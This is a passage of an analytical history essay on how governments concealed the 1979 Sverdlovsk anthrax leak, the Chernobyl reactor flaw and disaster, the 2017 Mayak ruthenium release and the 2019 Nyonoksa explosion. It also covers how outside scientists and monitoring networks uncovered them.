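In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union's allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with "yellow rain," a fungal poison said to fall as a yellow spray. Meselson and other scientists investigated and concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings, and the charge was never substantiated. Like the Sverdlovsk charge, it came from the US government, was aimed at the Soviet Union and concerned the same treaty. It was reasonable to trust the US government less afterward, especially as most of its evidence on Sverdlovsk was still classified and outsiders had to take its word.

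### What should an outsider have believed in 1985?

An outsider in 1985 had the émigré reports, the American charge, three thin articles in Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals, and repeated refusals. The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* lists a July 1983 request to visit. The official handling it turned it down that autumn, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner.

On that evidence, a leak was more likely than bad meat, perhaps by two or three to one. If meat was the cause, even the lowest reported death toll would have made this the worst outbreak of intestinal anthrax on record in the Soviet Union. It would also have happened by chance in one of the few Soviet cities that the American press had already linked to germ weapons. The region's history of animal anthrax makes that coincidence less surprising, but not enough to make meat the likelier cause. The Soviet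 refusals were weak evidence of a leak. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners anyway, and the Soviet Union did not publish even ordinary health statistics, so the government might well have refused even if there had been no leak.

The failure of the yellow rain claim was a reason to give less weight to American assertions, but not to believe the Soviet government, which had an obvious motive to lie. The American government claimed both that spores had leaked from a military laboratory and that the laboratory was breaking the treaty. It would have helped to judge these claims separately, because the treaty allows defensive research such as work on vaccines. A person could accept that there had been a leak and suspend judgment on whether the laboratory was working on weapons.

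As they learned more, some scientists became more inclined to believe the false Soviet explanation. At the Moscow talks in August 1986, Nikiforov showed 14 color autopsy photographs, with badly damaged intestines. Meselson's notes record that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged, but that the lymph nodes around the lungs were black and dead. Damage in that area later proved to be the sign of inhaled anthrax, though the 1986 account described blackened nodes throughout the body. After a trip to Moscow the same year, the Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg wrote that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true."

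In April 1988 Burgasov, Nikiforov and a colleague presented their case to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Meselson called the account plausible in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), and wrote that more Soviet documentation might remove "any remaining reasonable doubt" that the outbreak was natural. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He now says he was only passing on what the Russians had told him and that readers took it for his own belief, but the 1988 article reads as his own assessment.

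All the new evidence came from the government under suspicion, which had chosen what to show. The detail made the government's story seem better tested, though nobody independent had tested any of it. Meselson kept saying that somebody had to go to Sverdlovsk, and kept asking to go himself.

### Mapping the dead

He got there in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and again in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published the results in *Science*. Because the KGB had taken the hospital records, they pieced the outbreak together from other sources:

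- a Russian government list of 68 people who had died, with their addresses, compiled from KGB records in order to compensate the families
- interviews about 43 of the dead and 9 survivors, directed by Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist who was married to Meselson
- 66 grave markers in the part of a cemetery reserved for anthrax victims
- the pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- hospital lists of about 110 patients, and full case histories of five survivors

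This gave them 77 cases, of whom 66 had died. The interviewers mainly wanted to know where each person had been during the day in the first week of April. The team knew where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, lived and worked. It mapped most workers at their workplaces and military reservists at their base. Pensioners, night workers and people on vacation were mapped at home. That placed 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, from Compound 19 south-southeast to the edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. The remaining six included a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, whose jobs could have taken them through it.

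The leak can be dated from five victims who lived and worked in other parts of the city but had attended reserve classes at the army base next to the laboratory. The classes began at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first victims fell ill on 4 April, so the exposure must have happened in the daytime within that interval. Weather reports from the city's airport show that over those days the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of reports gave that direction. At the day's wind speed of about five meters per second, a cloud would have crossed the whole strip in under 15 minutes.

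Six villages with anthrax among their livestock lay along the same line, extended into the countryside. In the farthest, Abramovo, 50 kilometers from the laboratory, seven sheep and a cow belonging to different owners died or had to be slaughtered, starting on 5 April. Meselson had noticed in 1980 that four villages named in a Soviet veterinary journal lay in a straight line, and had thought there might be a highway there.

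None of this fits bad meat, which people would have carried home in every direction whatever the wind was doing.

The study also removed the old objection about timing. If everyone breathed in the spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to appear. The textbook incubation period came from very few human cases, and experiments on monkeys, some published in 1956, had already shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and that smaller doses take longer to cause illness. A search of the older literature in 1980 would have greatly weakened the best scientific argument against a leak.

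How much anthrax escaped is less certain. About 2 percent of the workers in a pipe shop 2.8 kilometers downwind died. To estimate the dose they inhaled, the team used an American military estimate that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them, and monkey data in which each tenfold change in dose moved the death rate by 0.7 standard deviations. Together, these imply that about nine spores would kill 2 percent of people. A standard model of how plumes spread then gives a release of four billion spores, or a few milligrams. If the lethal dose was higher and everyone was equally susceptible, the estimate is 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

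William Patrick, who had spent 30 years in the American germ-weapons program, said he and other experts "hooted" at these figures because they thought the release must have involved pounds. The amount matters because pounds would imply production, while a gram could have come from permitted research. Alibek's description of industrial production supports the larger figure, at least on the plant's purpose. The map is not enough to settle this, and the study did not establish what the laboratory had been doing.

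### What the victims' tissue showed

Abramova and Grinberg's preserved specimens provided separate evidence that the victims had inhaled the spores, a conclusion the two had reached before the American team arrived. Later genetic tests on the tissue placed the bacterium in one of 12 known subgroups (Okinaka, Henrie and colleagues, 2008, *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*).

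Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, reconstructed nearly the whole anthrax genome from the tissue of two victims, even though formalin had broken the DNA into fragments and only 1.2 percent of what they sequenced came from anthrax. The strain was closely related to a Russian vaccine strain and showed no sign of genetic engineering, which refuted a 37-year-old Western suspicion that it had been engineered. The genome is weak evidence about the source of the outbreak, though, because a sick cow in the Urals might have carried much the same strain. Samples from two victims also can't rule out other strains in the rest.

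### How the files opened, and how far

Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness did not bring an official admission. In 1989, the year the Soviet government admitted the Kyshtym explosion, senior officials discussed what to say about Sverdlovsk and decided to keep the natural-causes story. Hoffman (2010) published the internal memorandum that records this, along with the argument that followed, in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov replied that there had been no accident, and that exchanging information would contradict all Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

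Yazov's memo suggests that Kyshtym was easier to admit because a waste explosion broke no treaty. By then a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, had defected and was describing the weapons program to the British. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze was to meet the American secretary of state that August, and his talking points still included a denial that the country had any such weapons.

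Soviet officials also kept secrets from one another. Meselson recalls that a Soviet diplomat in Geneva had to declare the laboratory's location under the treaty but could not get the coordinates from the Defense Ministry. The diplomat asked Meselson, who supplied them.

Boris Yeltsin, who became Russia's leader when the Soviet Union broke up, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he privately told President Bush that the American accusation was true. The official admission came that May, 13 years after the leak, when a newspaper quoted him as saying the KGB had admitted that military work was the cause. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet, Yeltsin said nobody had asked him.

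Yeltsin's government also let the investigators in, though personal contacts mattered a lot. Yeltsin's environmental adviser had once spent an evening with Meselson in Baltimore, and the formal invitation came through a physicist who had worked with Donald Ellis. The list of the dead existed because a member of parliament had asked Yeltsin whether her constituents were owed compensation.

Russia's disclosure was only partial. Yeltsin gave no details with his statement, and within months the head of his own committee on chemical and biological disarmament publicly doubted that the laboratory was responsible. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general at the Defense Ministry, told a newspaper that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19. He also suggested that spores might have come from infected cow carcasses burned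 in a factory furnace, and said a computer analysis had favored sabotage. Some Russian officials still hold to the tainted-meat story, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*.

Russia had still not let Western inspectors into the laboratory when PBS Frontline interviewed Alibek. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the exact toll may never be known, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) notes.

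The accident led the Soviet government to move anthrax production from Sverdlovsk to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which made a strain three times as lethal. American officials learned how large the plant was only after Kazakhstan became independent and let them visit in 1995. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Sverdlovsk remains the only well-documented accident in a state germ-weapons program since the treaty took effect in 1975, but there were almost certainly others.

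## Chernobyl, 1986: warnings that did not travel upward

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, so it became public much sooner than the accidents at Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk. But a more useful warning had existed within the state for over two years before the explosion. The reactor's designers knew that an emergency shutdown could briefly raise its power, but the people in the control room were unaware of this.

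### How a shutdown could speed up the reactor

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also called INSAG-7, is the fullest account of the flaw. In it, safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their 1986 report. It also reprints a 1991 study by a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator.

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, in which water flows past uranium fuel in tubes that run through a large block of graphite. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which split more atoms. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them better at splitting uranium, while the water absorbs some of them. When the water boils to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction can speed up, make more heat and boil more water.

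Operators slow the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out before the absorbing part could take effect. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so for a few seconds the reaction at the bottom of the core sped up. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully.

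This mattered only when nearly all the rods were up. According to studies made after the accident, an emergency shutdown strongly slowed the reaction with the equivalent of about 30 rods still in the core, but sped it up for the first eight seconds with only seven. The operating rules required at least 15, but the number fell to between six and eight during the test, as Boris Shcherbina, who led the government inquiry, told the Soviet leadership that July. Operators ordered the shutdown 36 seconds into the test, and the reactor exploded about six seconds later.

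The IAEA's advisers think the control rods were probably decisive, but they doubt anyone will ever know for certain. Failing pumps or a burst fuel channel could have set off much the same accident.

### Who knew about the flaw

On 30 November 1975 an RBMK near Leningrad had an accident that released radioactivity. The RBMK came from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made the country's nuclear weapons. Officially, the cause was a badly made fuel channel, but in 1976 a commission of that ministry recommended work on a faster shutdown system. The regulator's study reasonably infers that the commission's members blamed the design. Nobody acted on the advice or told the managers of other RBMK plants what had really happened.

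In September 1982 a fuel channel broke in Chernobyl's reactor 1, and radiation escaped. Officials covered up the accident with measures that a KGB report described as meant "to prevent panic and provocative rumors", according to Rappler's (2021) article on files released by Ukraine's security service.

In late 1983, engineers starting up new reactors measured the rod effect directly, both at Ignalina in Lithuania and in the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. They proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully raised. In 1984 the chief designer's organization told every RBMK plant that it intended to set this limit at 150 of the 211 rods. It never did, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten." Many people in the industry assumed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

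The designers had written to the plants about the flaw, but nobody explained to the operators what it meant. Their manual treated the minimum number of rods as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not indicate that the emergency button depended on it. Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's director, later said he hadn't known the reason for the 15-rod limit, or that something similar to the 1982 accident had happened at Leningrad.

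The operators were partly to blame. They broke the 15-rod rule, ran the test at less than a third of the planned power and changed the procedure on the spot. The IAEA's advisers still call their actions "most ill judged." But people who trust a shutdown button will take risks they would avoid if they knew it might fail.

The KGB had its own informants and knew more than the control room operators did. According to United24 Media, its files contain repeated warnings about the RBMK's poor reliability and lack of a containment structure. These warnings did travel upward, but to people who couldn't fix a reactor. LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026) argues that the KGB sent its findings on construction flaws to the Communist Party's governing bodies, not to the responsible ministry or to specialists.

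### From the explosion to the announcement

In the first hours, staff at the plant could not measure how bad the radiation was. The plant's director, Bryukhanov (1986), signed a report that day giving radiation levels of up to 1,000 microroentgens per second close to the accident, or 3.6 roentgens per hour. This figure was almost certainly the top of the scale on the plant's ordinary instruments. By 3:30 a.m. the levels were clearly off the scale, according to Zerkalo's *The Two Realities*. The only wide-range instrument anyone could find hit its limit of 1,000 roentgens per hour and broke. In places, the radiation was at least 280 times what the director reported, and an hour's exposure would usually have been fatal. His report described the situation in Pripyat, the plant's town of 45,000 people, as normal.

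This version moved up the hierarchy quickly. Vorotnikov (1986), in *From the Diary of Vitaly I. Vorotnikov*, recorded how it reached the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, of which he was a member. During the night a party official telephoned Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary in charge of energy, and passed on the director's account that there had been an explosion and a fire, that the fire was out, and that the reactor was apparently undamaged. Dolgikh immediately told Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. The Energy Ministry's first written report to Moscow added that health officials saw no need to evacuate the town. It is hard to tell whether Bryukhanov was lying or could not believe that the reactor was destroyed.

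A government commission under Shcherbina flew out later on Saturday. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov recalled that the information had been "more or less calm" until the commission arrived. The Ukrainian government received a report at 11:20 that morning. Belarus, which lay downwind, received none, according to its party leader. People in Pripyat went about their Saturday. Vladimir Gubarev, the science editor of *Pravda*, later wrote to the party's Central Committee that the radiation situation in the town had been clear within an hour, but local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow. His letter is in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection published by the National Security Archive, an American research group.

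Moscow decided to evacuate once the commission had seen the site. The buses left on Sunday afternoon, about a day and a half after the explosion. Residents had 50 minutes to get ready (Plokhy, 2018, *The Chernobyl Cover-Up*).

At 7:30 on Monday morning, an employee's shoes set off a radiation detector at Forsmark, a nuclear plant about 150 kilometers north of Stockholm. Managers first suspected a leak at their own plant and sent some 800 people away, according to the Kyiv Post. But *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986) reports that the contaminated workers were on their way into the plant, and that inspectors also found radioactivity on cars and in puddles. High readings soon came from elsewhere in Sweden and from Finland.

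Swedish experts worked out that the source was probably in the southwestern Soviet Union. When the Swedish embassy in Moscow asked about it, Soviet officials denied that there had been an accident. The embassy asked again that afternoon and still got no confirmation, according to the Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse*. A man named Persson, who had raised the alarm without telling his bosses, was afraid that he had caused a diplomatic crisis over nothing. The Soviet announcement that evening was a few sentences long and gave no radiation figures.

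The Politburo had met the same day, and its discussion survives in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). Dolgikh now reported 1,000 roentgens near the reactor. The head of the KGB said that the population was calm, but that only a small circle of people knew. Gorbachev wanted a statement quickly, while Dolgikh wanted to contain the radiation first. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway.

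Dobrynin's remark shows that Soviet leaders expected other countries to detect the accident and saw this as a reason to announce it. The transcript does not mention Sweden, so it cannot settle whether Sweden forced the announcement, as is often said. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) shows that the CIA also learned of the accident that Monday, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement. Unlike the CIA after Kyshtym, the Swedes had no informants to protect and had a population to warn, so they told the world within hours.

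### Why bad news stalls

On 3 July 1986 the Politburo questioned the officials responsible. Most of them blamed somebody else, according to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), so their accusations deserve some caution. Their descriptions of how the industry worked are more useful because they suggest why a sensible official might not report bad news.

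Punishment was one reason warnings did not travel upward. After the 1982 accident, the chief engineer lost his post and the director received a reprimand, but the ministry's investigation never established the cause. Anyone watching could conclude that somebody would lose their job after an accident, whether or not the industry learned from it. Local officials in Wuhan had similar reasons to stay silent in 2019.

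Production targets made this worse. Bryukhanov earned double salary for meeting the plant's electricity quota, and his employees' pay also depended on output, so stopping a reactor to investigate something odd cost everyone money. There was plenty to investigate, since Soviet nuclear plants had had 1,042 emergency shutdowns in five years, 104 of them at Chernobyl. Shcherbina said that ministries had discussed these cases one by one, but that nobody had drawn general conclusions from them.

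The industry was also compartmentalized, with one ministry designing the reactor and another running it. When Gorbachev asked who was responsible for Chernobyl's 104 failures, the design ministry's deputy minister for safety answered that the station belonged to the Ministry of Energy. The regulator could not make up for this split because it was part of the design ministry until 1984.

Some officials also seem to have preferred not to know. The Energy Ministry's board had not discussed nuclear plant safety since 1983. In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), Gorbachev recalls that officials "gagged" Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, after a 1979 debate about building nuclear stations in populated areas. *Pravda* had held up the industry as a benchmark of safety, so an engineer who reported a serious flaw was contradicting the party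 newspaper as well as his boss.

### Five levels at 80 percent

A little arithmetic shows how much can be lost even when most officials are honest. Suppose a warning has to pass through five levels, and each independently passes it on with a probability of 0.8. These numbers are only an illustration. The chance that it reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

So two warnings in three disappear, although every official passes on four out of five. With only two levels, 64 percent would get through.

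This calculation leaves out parallel channels. If a second chain of five levels, such as the KGB's, carries the same warning independently, the chance that at least one copy arrives rises to 55 percent, and with three chains it rises to 70 percent. But real channels are rarely independent. The KGB had its own report on the day of the explosion (Bykhov (1986), *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP*), but a second report adds little if its author relies on the same plant staff and the same inadequate instruments. A separate reporting line for safety inspectors in a government-run AI project would have the same weakness if the inspectors saw only the test results that the developers gave them.

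Officials in one chain aren't independent either. If they all fear the same minister, they will tend to make the same choice about whether to pass a warning on. If all five always decided alike, the warning would get through 80 percent of the time, so the simple calculation may underestimate its chances.

The calculation is too optimistic about the content of reports, because it assumes that a report arrives either intact or not at all. On the night of the explosion, every level did its job and the report went from the plant to Gorbachev in a few hours, but it was wrong. The calculation also covers only warnings that travel upward. The warning about the rods started near the top, among the designers, and needed to travel down to the control room.

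### The 1986 convention on early notification

Governments responded quickly to the three days of silence. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It requires a country to notify others "forthwith" if an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The country must report the time, place and nature of the accident, and supply data to help others limit the harm.

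The duty to notify covers reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and the transport of nuclear material. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, for which the convention provides only that countries "may" notify. The five recognized nuclear powers said at the time that they would do so voluntarily, but breaking that promise would have few consequences. The exemption made it easier for them to join, but it leaves out the most secretive programs.

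Because of the border condition, the convention would probably not have required Moscow to report the Kyshtym explosion, whose contamination stayed inside the Soviet Union. It likely would not have covered the accidents at Leningrad in 1975 and Chernobyl in 1982 either, and those were the ones other RBMK operators needed to hear about. The convention provides no inspectors to find unreported accidents and no penalty for silence, so other countries still rely on their own instruments, as they did in 2017 and 2019. Countries are still joining, including Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan in 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

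### How full was the Soviet disclosure?

One could argue that Chernobyl is a poor example of concealment, because the Soviet government became open about it within months. On 9 May it told the head of the IAEA that it was willing to share information. From 25 to 29 August Soviet scientists presented a long account of the accident to foreign experts in Vienna and answered their questions. They admitted that steam could speed up the reaction, which was a serious weakness in the design. The government had shown no comparable openness after Kyshtym or Sverdlovsk.

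The Soviet scientists left the flaw in the control rods out of their account. Shcherbina had told the Politburo in July that the rods could make things worse as they began to enter the core, that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" and that the country should stop planning new ones. The public statement that month blamed "gross breaches" of the rules, and officials went on calling such reactors safe (Papers Past, *'Gross breaches' caused accident*). In Vienna, Soviet experts again put nearly all the blame on the operators. They told the IAEA's advisers that the rules forbade running the reactor at such low power, although no such rule existed. The advisers found the whole account plausible and did not look for another explanation.

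Yet the Soviet scientists had also handed over data on control rod positions and the distribution of power in the core. When Western analysts tried to reproduce the accident from these data, steam alone did not seem to explain so violent a surge, so they looked for another cause and identified the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987. Partial disclosure revealed the rods' role because, unlike the Soviet doctors' story about bad meat in Sverdlovsk, it included numbers that outsiders could check.

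The government was much less open about people's health. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament, copied the secret minutes of the Politburo's Chernobyl group in December 1991, after officials had refused her permission. The minutes for 8 May 1986 record that the Health Ministry was raising the public's permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Those for 12 May record 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Yaroshinskaya believes that officials then emptied the hospitals by redefining who was ill. The minutes she quotes don't establish this, since the number of patients was still rising after the limits changed and many may have been there only for observation.

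The group's handling of food, as recorded in the minutes, is harder to excuse. On 22 August, three days before the Vienna meeting opened, the group dealt with thousands of tons of radioactive meat. An attachment recommended spreading the meat around the country as widely as possible and mixing it into sausages and canned goods at a ratio of one part to ten parts normal meat.

Chernobyl therefore had several exposure lags, depending on the fact in question:

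| Fact | Who knew, and when | When outsiders learned it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reactor had exploded | Plant staff, 26 April 1986 | 28 April 1986 | Under 3 days |
| Lowering the rods could raise the power | Designers and startup engineers, late 1983 | 1987 | About 4 years |
| The Politburo group's minutes on patients and meat | Soviet leaders, 1986 | 1992 | About 6 years |
| The Leningrad accident pointed to a design fault | Ministry commission, 1976 | 1991–92 | About 15 years |

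Foreign monitoring shortened only the first of these, because instruments in Sweden could detect fallout but not a design fault or a hospital count. Restrictions inside the country lasted longer. In November 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev, protesting that officials were obstructing a nuclear engineer's account of Chernobyl. He argued that it made no sense for foreigners to know more about the disaster than Soviet citizens did.

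## Ruthenium in 2017 and Nyonoksa in 2019: releases detected from abroad

After Chernobyl, European governments built or strengthened networks of stations that sample the air for radioactivity. In autumn 2017 these stations detected a cloud of ruthenium-106 that very probably came from Mayak, the plant where the Kyshtym explosion happened. Russia has never admitted that it did. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian navy test range near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five people, and within days several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad.

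### How to trace a release from far away

A monitoring station is basically a pump that draws air through a filter of glass fiber or plastic, at some stations more than 1,000 cubic meters an hour. Technicians usually change the filter once a week, press it into a pellet and put it next to a gamma-ray detector. Most radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the detector can identify the isotopes on the filter and measure how much of each there is. Ruthenium-106 emits no gamma rays, but it decays into rhodium-106, which does.

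European laboratories can detect ruthenium-106 in air at concentrations between 0.1 and 10 millionths of a becquerel per cubic meter. A becquerel is one atomic decay per second, so at one millionth, a single atom decays in each cubic meter about every 12 days.

The mix of isotopes helps to identify the source. A damaged reactor releases many isotopes at once, so when ruthenium-106 turned up almost alone, France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN (2017), ruled out a reactor accident. Investigators can also estimate how long ago fuel left a reactor by comparing isotopes that decay at different rates. Ruthenium-103 loses half its activity in 39 days and ruthenium-106 in 372, so the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days after the fuel leaves the reactor.

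Starting from one reading, modelers can run the winds in weather records backward to trace the path the air followed, called a back-trajectory. With many readings, they can simulate releases at different places and times and keep those that best reproduce the measurements.

In Europe, much of this work goes through the Ring of Five, an informal network that laboratories in Sweden, West Germany, Finland, Norway and Denmark founded in the mid-1980s. It has since grown to 22 countries. Its scientists write to one another directly when they find something odd, so they can raise an alert without a minister's approval.

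The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a more formal system to detect secret nuclear tests. About 80 of its over 300 stations sample the air, and the rest detect shaking in the ground or sound in water and air. The host country operates each station and sends the data to the CTBTO in Vienna, which shares them with countries that have signed the treaty. Researchers need a confidentiality agreement to see the data.

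### The ruthenium cloud

On Monday 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106. Most laboratories in the network change their filters on Mondays, and by the end of the day colleagues in the Czech Republic, Austria and Norway had found it too. National authorities were publishing notices within two days.

The fullest study, *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019), gathered more than 1,100 air readings. The highest, from Romania, was 0.176 becquerels per cubic meter, far too low to harm anyone. But nobody had detected this isotope in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl, and traces reached Florida and Mongolia.

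IRSN had already announced in November 2017 that the source probably lay between the Volga and the Urals. To narrow it down, Masson and colleagues started from the highest reading, at Zimnicea in Romania on 30 September, and traced the winds backward. Some of the air had passed close to Mayak between the evening of 25 September and noon on the 26th. This alone is weak evidence, because only two of the day's back-trajectories went very near the plant.

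A companion study, *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, used readings from across the continent to compare the nuclear plants in the southern Urals as possible sources. Mayak fitted the readings best, with most of the release on 26 September. The simulation came within a factor of five of the real reading 72 percent of the time, which is reasonably close given that the readings varied more than a hundred-thousandfold.

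Both studies put the release at about 250 terabecquerels (trillion becquerels) of ruthenium-106. That is roughly two grams, or about a tenth of the ruthenium-106 that escaped from Mayak in 1957.

### A failed order for a physics experiment

The filters held about one becquerel of ruthenium-103 for every 3,700 of ruthenium-106. From that ratio, Masson and colleagues calculated that the fuel had left its reactor only 530 to 590 days earlier. Plants that reprocess spent fuel, dissolving it to separate out useful materials, normally let it cool for at least three years first, because recently removed fuel is hotter and more radioactive.

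Mayak had a reason to process spent fuel early. Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory needed a very strong source of cerium-144 for SOX, an experiment to look for a hypothetical particle called the sterile neutrino. The source had to fit in a capsule less than 15 centimeters across, and Mayak was the only plant that could make it. Cerium-144 decays quickly, so fresher fuel yields a more concentrated product. Cutting the fuel's cooling time from three years to two raises the concentration by more than 140 percent.

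In December 2017 the leaders of SOX emailed their colleagues that "unexpected problems" had occurred while the material was being purified, according to Science News' *How a 2017 radioactive plume may be tied to Russia*. The funders canceled the experiment two months later. In Physics World's *Experts point to Russia as source of radioactive ruthenium leak*, Georg Steinhauser, who led the 2019 study with Olivier Masson, still calls the link a hypothesis, but says it "makes perfect sense." The hypothesis would explain the place, the timing and the unusual age of the fuel. But nobody outside Russia has seen the plant's records, and no witness has come forward. Steinhauser thinks workers may have died, but this is also a guess.

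Later work showed that the fuel was not military. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, measured the stable isotopes of ruthenium on a filter from Vienna. Their ratios depend on how much of the fuel's energy came from splitting plutonium rather than uranium, and that share grows the longer the fuel stays in a reactor. The ratios matched fully used fuel from a Russian-designed power reactor, not fuel irradiated briefly to make plutonium for weapons. So if the cloud came from Mayak, Russia concealed a civilian accident and did not have the excuse of protecting a weapon's design.

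### Russia's denials

On 9 October, a week after the first alert, regional authorities in the Urals denied any release. On 20 November Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, reported that a station near Mayak had recorded ruthenium-106 at 986 times the background level, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). The figure is less alarming than it sounds because normal air contains practically no ruthenium-106, so almost any amount would be a large multiple of the background level. The report mattered because it officially confirmed that the cloud had been over the southern Urals in late September.

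Other parts of the government objected at once. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation that owns Mayak, said there had been no incidents at its plants. The Environment Ministry complained of an "incompetent evaluation" by Roshydromet, the weather service, as The Moscow Times' *Radiation Levels Well Below Limits, Russian Agencies Say* (2017) reported. Roshydromet's head replied that the agency had withheld nothing, but that the data could not show where the pollution came from.

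Mayak argued in Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* that a reprocessing accident would have released dozens of other isotopes too. This is mistaken, because ruthenium can form a gas, ruthenium tetroxide, that escapes while most other fission products stay in the acid. Failures at the French La Hague plant released ruthenium-106 into the air twice in 2001.

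The plant also pointed to the high readings in Romania, some 3,000 kilometers away, but those were high because Romanian stations changed filters every few hours. The cloud usually passed in a day or two, so a filter that ran for a week collected mostly clean air, which lowered its average reading. When Masson and colleagues recalculated every reading as a seven-day average, Romania no longer stood out. The cloud was also about 600 kilometers wide when it reached Romania, so it must have traveled a long way.

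In December a commission led by Rosatom suggested that a satellite with a ruthenium battery had burned up in the atmosphere. The IAEA found that no such satellite had come down, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Says Falling Satellite Could Have Been Source Of Radioactive Cloud* (2017). A satellite would also have left more ruthenium at high altitude, but mountaintop stations recorded less than stations in the valleys.

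Russia's best argument is that the soil around Mayak would be far more contaminated if the plant were the source. Rafael Arutyunyan, of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Nuclear Safety Institute, said it would hold hundreds of thousands of times the normal amount of ruthenium. A French group, CRIIRAD, sampled eight places in December 2017, none closer than 16 kilometers from the plant, and found clear contamination in only one. Masson and colleagues acknowledge that this is less than one might expect from a major release, but answer that eight samples can easily miss a narrow plume and that scientists don't understand well how gaseous ruthenium settles. Their reply is reasonable, but the soil results remain the main gap in the case against Mayak.

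More samples from nearer the source might have filled that gap. The Nuclear Safety Institute convened an international commission, whose members agreed in January 2018 that the ruthenium came from fresh spent fuel but not on where that fuel had been. European regulators then asked for on-site measurements. The request "did not receive a positive answer," according to ENSREG's *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, and the commission never reached a joint conclusion about the source.

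The closest thing to an admission came in mid-December 2017, when Yuri Morkov, a senior manager at Mayak, conceded that the plant's reprocessing routinely releases some ruthenium-106, but called the amount insignificant. The environmental group Bellona (2017) described his remarks as "a small step." By 2020 no country had accepted responsibility for the release.

### The explosion near Nyonoksa

The explosion on 8 August 2019 at a missile test site on the White Sea killed five Rosatom employees, and some reports added two military deaths. The Defense Ministry first said that radiation was normal. Roshydromet later reported that levels in the nearby city of Severodvinsk had risen to between 4 and 16 times normal and fallen back within two and a half hours. Residents rushed to buy iodine. Nobody warned staff at a regional hospital that three of the injured had been exposed to radiation, and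 staff members later had to sign nondisclosure agreements.

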